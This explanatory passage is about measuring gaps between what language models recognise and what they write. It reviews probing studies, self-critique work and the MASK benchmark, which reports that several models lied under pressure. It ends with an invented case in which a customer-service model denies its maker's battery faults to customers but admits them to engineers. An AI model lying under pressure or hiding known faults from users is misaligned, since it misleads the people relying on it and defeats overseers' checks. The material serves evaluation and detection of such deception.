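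A model's gap can depend on which wrong answers a judging test uses. Suppose a model always writes the new answer but accepts both the new and the old one when judging. If the test uses the old answer as the wrong one, the model's balanced accuracy is 50%, or 0 after the correction for guessing, and its gap is −100 points. If the test instead uses an unrelated drug that the model always rejects, the same model scores 100% and has no gap.

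#### The same pattern in larger models

Davidson and colleagues also tested commercial models from OpenAI and Google on share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models tended to do well at both tasks on recent and widely reported events and badly at both on the most obscure ones, with gaps appearing for events in between.

For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 wrote the right score 50% of the time. It accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time, which gives a balanced accuracy of 84%. The raw gap between this and its writing accuracy is 34 points, but correcting for guessing reduces it to 18.

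Verification can still be useful here. If two people disagree about a score and one of them is right, these rates imply that the model will accept only the right score about 70% of the time and only the wrong one about 2% of the time. Otherwise it will accept both or neither. This calculation assumes the two judgements are independent, which they may not be.

Asking the models to reason for longer did not meaningfully change their written accuracy or overall verification score. Smaller versions of the same models had larger gaps. The accept-both pattern also appeared in a weaker form when the researchers asked whether a song held a certain place in the Billboard Hot 100 in a given week. The models rejected the song that held that place a week earlier or later less often than they rejected a random song from the top ten. The models may simply have had an imprecise record of the dates.

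The researchers couldn't control the commercial models' training data, so a fact's year and subject only roughly indicate how often it appeared there. But a model has no obvious reason to hide an old basketball score, so these results are good evidence that poor recall alone can produce a large gap.

Refusals can also produce a gap. GPT-5.4 Nano refused most requests to produce the less widely reported facts, but it wasn't similarly cautious when asked to verify them. It would have got nearly all of the answers wrong anyway, so refusing lost it few correct answers. If a model could produce more of these facts, the same refusals could look like hidden knowledge if the evaluator counted them as wrong answers.

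### Flaws that a model detects but doesn't state

A gap is more worrying when a model can tell that an answer is flawed but doesn't say what the flaw is. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, looked for such a gap in language models at OpenAI. They trained each model to summarise a particular aspect of a text, to judge whether a summary contained a flaw, and to write a critique that named one. In one example, a summary said a story was set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique said the summary should have mentioned the video game Minecraft. Because the same model learned all three tasks, differences in how well it does them shouldn't come from one model knowing more than another.

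The researchers put the three abilities on the same scale by measuring the quality of the answers that each one produced:

- Generation ($G$) is the average quality of a single answer.
- Discrimination ($D$) is the quality when the model writes two answers and the software keeps the one that the model judges less likely to be flawed.
- Critique ($C$) is the quality when the software instead keeps the answer with the less damaging critique, after a person has checked whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is.

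Suppose a single answer is good 60% of the time. Choosing between two independent answers perfectly would raise this to 84%. If the model's judgements raise it to 72% and its critiques raise it to 66%, then

$$D - G = 12, \qquad C - G = 6, \qquad D - C = 6 \text{ points}$$

The last difference matters most here. When it is positive, the model's yes-or-no judgement reflects something its critiques leave out.

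This difference was positive for the summaries and for a logic task in which the model had to find true-or-false values that satisfied a set of conditions. It was negative for adding six-digit numbers and for answering reading-comprehension questions. Saunders and colleagues conclude that, on at least some tasks, their models had relevant knowledge that they didn't express as critiques.

The study also compared five models of increasing capability. The more capable models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, but their judgements also improved, and the difference between $D$ and $C$ stayed about the same. The difference may have shrunk with capability on most of the artificial tasks, but it grew on reading comprehension. Overall, the study found no clear evidence that the gap closes as models improve.

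Two features of the design affect the gap in opposite directions. Because a person checks the critiques, a model can get credit for a flaw it guessed correctly. This helps $C$, which makes a positive gap more notable. But $D$ can benefit from clues that aren't flaws at all. The researchers suggest that a model might recognise the style of a human writer whose summaries people often criticised and mark down a summary for that reason, in which case it would have no unstated flaw to report.

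These 2022 models learned only by imitating human examples, without reinforcement learning, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current systems.

#### Relying on a model's criticism

Critiques can help reviewers even when they are incomplete. In another experiment in the paper, people looked for flaws in summaries that others had written to mislead. They found the intended flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time when shown eight critiques from the model.

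Over half of the planted flaws still got through. When a model lists only minor complaints, the gap between $D$ and $C$ is a reason to doubt that it found nothing worse. One precaution is to show reviewers the model's yes-or-no judgement next to its critiques. If the model rates an answer as very likely flawed but its critiques are all trivial, a person should check the answer more closely.

### Evidence of knowledge missing from the output

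Saunders and colleagues measured judgement from the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Other researchers have used a probe, a simple classifier that they train on the model's internal activations to predict, for example, whether an answer is correct.

#### A 40-point difference in an early model

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, trained probes on LLaMA 7B to tell true answers from false ones on TruthfulQA. They reported a 40-percentage-point difference between the probe's accuracy and the accuracy of the model's written answers, and took it as a sign of a major gap between the information inside the model and in its output.

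The two figures aren't directly comparable, though. The best probe was 83.3% accurate on a task where guessing gives 50%, while 31.6% of the model's written answers were truthful. The gap is 52 points, or about 35 after correcting for guessing. The researchers also seem to have split the answers at random when training the probes, so answers to the same question could have appeared in both the training and test sets. This would make the probes look more accurate on new questions than they are.

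#### Answers that never appear in 1,000 attempts

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, made a fairer comparison by applying the same measure to the probe and to the model's own probabilities. They asked three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a certain book. Each model answered every question 1,000 times, and the researchers added the correct answer if it hadn't appeared. They then calculated

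$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer}}$$

In one example, Gemma-2-9B was asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58.

| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
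| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.465 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The model's probabilities put three of them in the right order, so $K$ is 0.375. The probe puts all eight in the right order, so $K$ is 1.

Across all three models and four kinds of fact, the probe gave a higher $K$ than any score based on the model's output probabilities. The relative advantage averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. The best output score came from asking the model whether an answer was true, so asking directly recovered some of the knowledge missing from the written answers.

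On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though it had not appeared in 1,000 sampled answers. The share was 7.2% under a stricter count, which included only questions where no correct answer had appeared in any wording and the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1%.

Some of these cases could be luck. With only four wrong candidates, as in the Volvo example, a random score would put a single correct answer first 20% of the time. The finding is more convincing for questions with many different wrong answers.

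Using the probe to pick one of the 1,000 samples raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, although a perfect choice would have reached 44.3%. Adding correct answers that were missing from the samples raised the probe's accuracy to 32.0%. Sampling more answers and choosing the best one therefore has a limit, because some correct answers that the probe would choose never come up.

#### Scores that collapse onto one label

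Sometimes the model's own scores contain the missing answer, but a bias towards one label hides it. In *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, Yan, Wang and Pan (2026) gave Qwen3.5 models logic problems with three possible answers (true, false and unknown) and scored the full text of each answer. The 9-billion-parameter model ranked "unknown" first on 999 of 1,000 problems, and its accuracy was 33.3%, the same as guessing. A probe on the same problems was 83.0% accurate.

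The researchers then added a constant $c_y$ to the score $s_y$ of each answer $y$ and chose the highest total:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \,(s_y + c_y)$$

They picked the constants without using the correct answers, so that the model would choose each label equally often on a separate set of problems. Here is how the correction worked on one problem whose answer was "true".

| Answer | Original score | Constant | Corrected score |
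|---|---|---|---|
| True | −5.89 | +3.25 | −2.64 |
| False | −6.18 | +1.55 | −4.63 |
| Unknown | −3.49 | 0 | −3.49 |

Accuracy rose from 33.3% to 60.2%. The constants were the same for every problem, so the information about each particular problem must already have been in the model's scores. When the researchers shuffled the corrected answers among the problems, accuracy fell well below the corrected score, so the gain didn't come only from choosing each label the right number of times. As few as 25 unlabelled problems were enough to set the constants.

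The correction didn't reliably help two Pythia models, and it required knowing that the three answers were equally common. The experiment still shows how a simple bias towards "unknown" can make a model look as if it is hiding an answer. Yan and colleagues overstate the case when they write that their results "definitively show" that many apparent reasoning failures are failures of expression. They tested only fixed labels, and the corrected accuracy was still well short of the probe's.

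#### Whether the model uses what a probe reads

A probe can pick up information that the model doesn't use to produce its answers. Activations may reflect how common, long or specific an answer is, and a probe can learn to use these features if they correlate with correctness. Training a probe on labelled answers also gives it information about the task that the model may never have had. A successful probe therefore shows that the answer can be extracted from the activations, but doesn't show that the model uses it.

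One way to test use is activation steering. Li and colleagues pushed LLaMA 7B's activations in different directions as it wrote.

| Direction of the push | Truthful answers |
|---|---|
| No push | 31.6% |
| Random | 32.3% |
| The direction that the probe learned | 36.3% |
| From the average false answer to the average true one | 45.1% |

A random push did almost nothing, so the effect depends on the direction. The test counts "I have no comment" as truthful, but the share of answers that were both truthful and informative also rose, from 30.5% to 42.3% with the most effective push. So the information can influence what the model writes. But pushing along the probe's own direction helped by less than 5 points, and an effect from an artificial push doesn't prove that the model relies on that information without one.

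The correction by Yan and colleagues uses the model's own scores and is too inflexible to learn the task, so its success is better evidence than a probe's success that the information reaches the output.

None of these results shows that a model conceals anything. Gemma's failure to write "Volvo Buses" looks like confusion between a bus and an engine. To find evidence of concealment, an evaluator needs to find a fact the model can write, then check whether the model stops writing it when there is a reason to withhold it.

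### Comparing a neutral answer with one given under pressure

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) designed such a test in *The MASK Benchmark*. Each of its 1,500 examples is built around a checkable statement, such as "the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%". The researchers ask the model about the statement neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions if it calls for a yes-or-no answer. They treat consistent replies as the model's belief. A separate prompt then puts the model in a situation that rewards a false statement, such as playing a press officer whose employer has claimed that poverty has almost disappeared.

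A judge model works out what each reply says about the statement. Accuracy measures whether the neutral answer matches the truth, and honesty measures whether the answer under pressure matches the neutral one. If the rate was in fact above 5%, the benchmark would label some possible results as follows.

| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Accurate? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Yes | Honest |
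| Above 5% | Below 5% | Yes | Lie |
| Below 5% | Below 5% | No | Honest |
| Below 5% | Above 5% | No | Lie |
| Above 5% | Avoids the question | Yes | Evasive |
| Inconsistent | Any | No clear belief | No belief |

In the third row, the model is wrong but honest. In the fourth, its statement under pressure is true but contradicts its neutral answer, so it counts as a lie. An ordinary factual test would have marked the statement under pressure correct in the fourth row and incorrect in the third.

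This design rules out the main ordinary explanation for a gap, which is that the model failed under pressure because the fact was impossible to recall. The model has already written the fact in its neutral answer.

#### What the benchmark found

The table shows results for 5 of the models. The remaining answers were evasive or came from models with no consistent belief.

| Model | Honest | Lied | Lied at least once in ten runs | Accuracy |
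|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 42.1% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 63.0% | 78.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.8% | 53.5% | 67.4% | 71.6% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 35.8% | 23.0% |

Grok 2 and DeepSeek-V3 had similar accuracy to each other, but Grok 2 lied more often. The small Llama model lied least of the five, yet it was also the least often honest, because most of its answers fell into neither group. A low rate of lying therefore isn't enough to call a model honest. (The paper's text says that no model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases, but its full results give Claude 3.7 Sonnet 47.6%.)

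Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but also lied more often (correlation of −0.60 between computing power and the share of examples without a lie). The link with lying arose partly because some small models had no consistent belief to contradict. When Ren and colleagues left those cases out, that link weakened, and it disappeared in the ten-run version. These results support the claim that greater capability didn't make the models more honest, but they are weaker evidence that it made them less honest.

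The labels seem reasonably reliable. They matched hand labels on 86.4% of a sample of 150. When the researchers followed up by asking GPT-4o whether its earlier statement was true, its replies, excluding evasive ones, agreed with the benchmark's labels 83.6% of the time.

The word "lie" needs care because the researchers assumed an intention to mislead from the situation and didn't test for one. Some prompts ask the model to write disinformation or to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, so a user may know that the text is false. The researchers also kept only prompts that encouraged false statements, so the rates don't estimate how often models lie in everyday use. Developers have replaced many of these models, which date from early 2025 or before, but the same comparison works on any model that answers questions.

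### A procedure for interpreting a gap

The checks below start with the cheapest explanations.

1. Remove faults in the test, such as cut-off answers, and count how often the model chooses each label. If it chooses "unknown" almost every time, the evaluator should correct for that bias before drawing any conclusion about knowledge.

2. Correct for chance, and use plausible wrong answers in the judging test. For facts that have changed, it's worth testing the old answer and an unrelated wrong answer separately.

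3. Compare the gap with the one expected for that kind of task. Obscure facts and difficult puzzles should produce larger gaps than famous facts. The best comparison is a set of questions of similar difficulty, on subjects equally common in public text, whose answers the model has no apparent reason to avoid.

4. Try more samples and clearer prompts. If the right answer appears in several of 20 samples, or as soon as the prompt asks for a specific name or date, unreliable recall or an unclear request probably explains the gap. If it never appears, that is weak evidence of concealment, because the models in *Inside-Out* failed to write some innocent facts in 1,000 attempts. The clearer prompt should explain the task without asking the model to be honest. Ren and colleagues found that such an instruction raised the honesty score of Llama-2-7B by 12.2 points, so it could hide the very problem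 that the next step looks for.

5. Change the topic, the audience or the incentive, one at a time. The strongest comparison keeps the question the same and changes only who is asking or what the answer would cost. If the model writes a fact in one situation and leaves it out in another, poor recall is an unlikely explanation.

Someone who compares 20 topics will probably find one that looks unusual by chance, so any pattern needs a second test on new questions.

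### Two models with equal gaps

Suppose a company that makes home batteries tests two models as customer assistants. It asks each model 400 questions on four topics, fixes the faults in the test and corrects the judging scores for guessing. The figures are invented.

| Topic | Model A, judging | Model A, writing | Model B, judging | Model B, writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the battery works | 80% | 68% | 80% | 80% |
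| Delivery and installation | 80% | 68% | 80% | 80% |
| Faults in rivals' batteries | 80% | 68% | 80% | 80% |
| Faults in the company's battery | 80% | 68% | 80% | 32% |
| Average | 80% | 68% | 80% | 68% |

Both models have an average gap of 12 points. Model A has the same gap on every topic, while Model B's entire gap comes from questions about the company's own faults, which could hurt the company if admitted to a customer. Questions about rivals' faults need the same technical knowledge, and Model B does well on them, so the subject of battery faults doesn't explain its gap.

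The company next takes ten samples per question. Model A gives the right answer at least once on 79% of the questions in each topic, so it can usually write the answers it recognises, but not in every sample. On questions about the company's own faults, Model B's figure rises only from 32% to 36% with ten samples, and a clearer prompt doesn't help either.

This could still be a recall problem, perhaps because little public text covers the company's faults. To check, the company asks the same 100 questions again but tells each model that the user is a company engineer. Model A's score barely changes, from 68% to 69%, but Model B's rises from 32% to 78%. Model B answers 48 questions correctly only for the engineer and 2 only for the customer, a split that would almost never happen by chance. Poor recall can't be the main cause, because Model B can answer most of the questions correctly.

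The next step is to read the 68 replies to customers that left out the right answer. Suppose 50 change the subject or decline to discuss faults, and 18 state that the battery has no known fault. Those 50 replies may result from an instruction in the system prompt to send complaints to the support team, which the company can check by removing the instruction and running the questions again. The 18 denials are more serious. If the model names the fault on 15 of those questions when an engineer asks, its denials to customers contradict its answers to the engineer, and a test like MASK would count those 15 denials as lies.

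The pattern doesn't show whether Model B has anything like an intention to deceive. The model may have learned from sales material that assistants don't admit faults to customers. Either way, the company shouldn't use Model B to tell customers about faults until the denials stop.

Model A's results look like ordinary unreliable recall, and letting it search the product manuals would probably help. Its gap is about the same across the topics and audiences tested, which is reassuring only for those topics and audiences. If the model will also answer safety inspectors' questions, the company would need to repeat the comparison with an inspector as the user.
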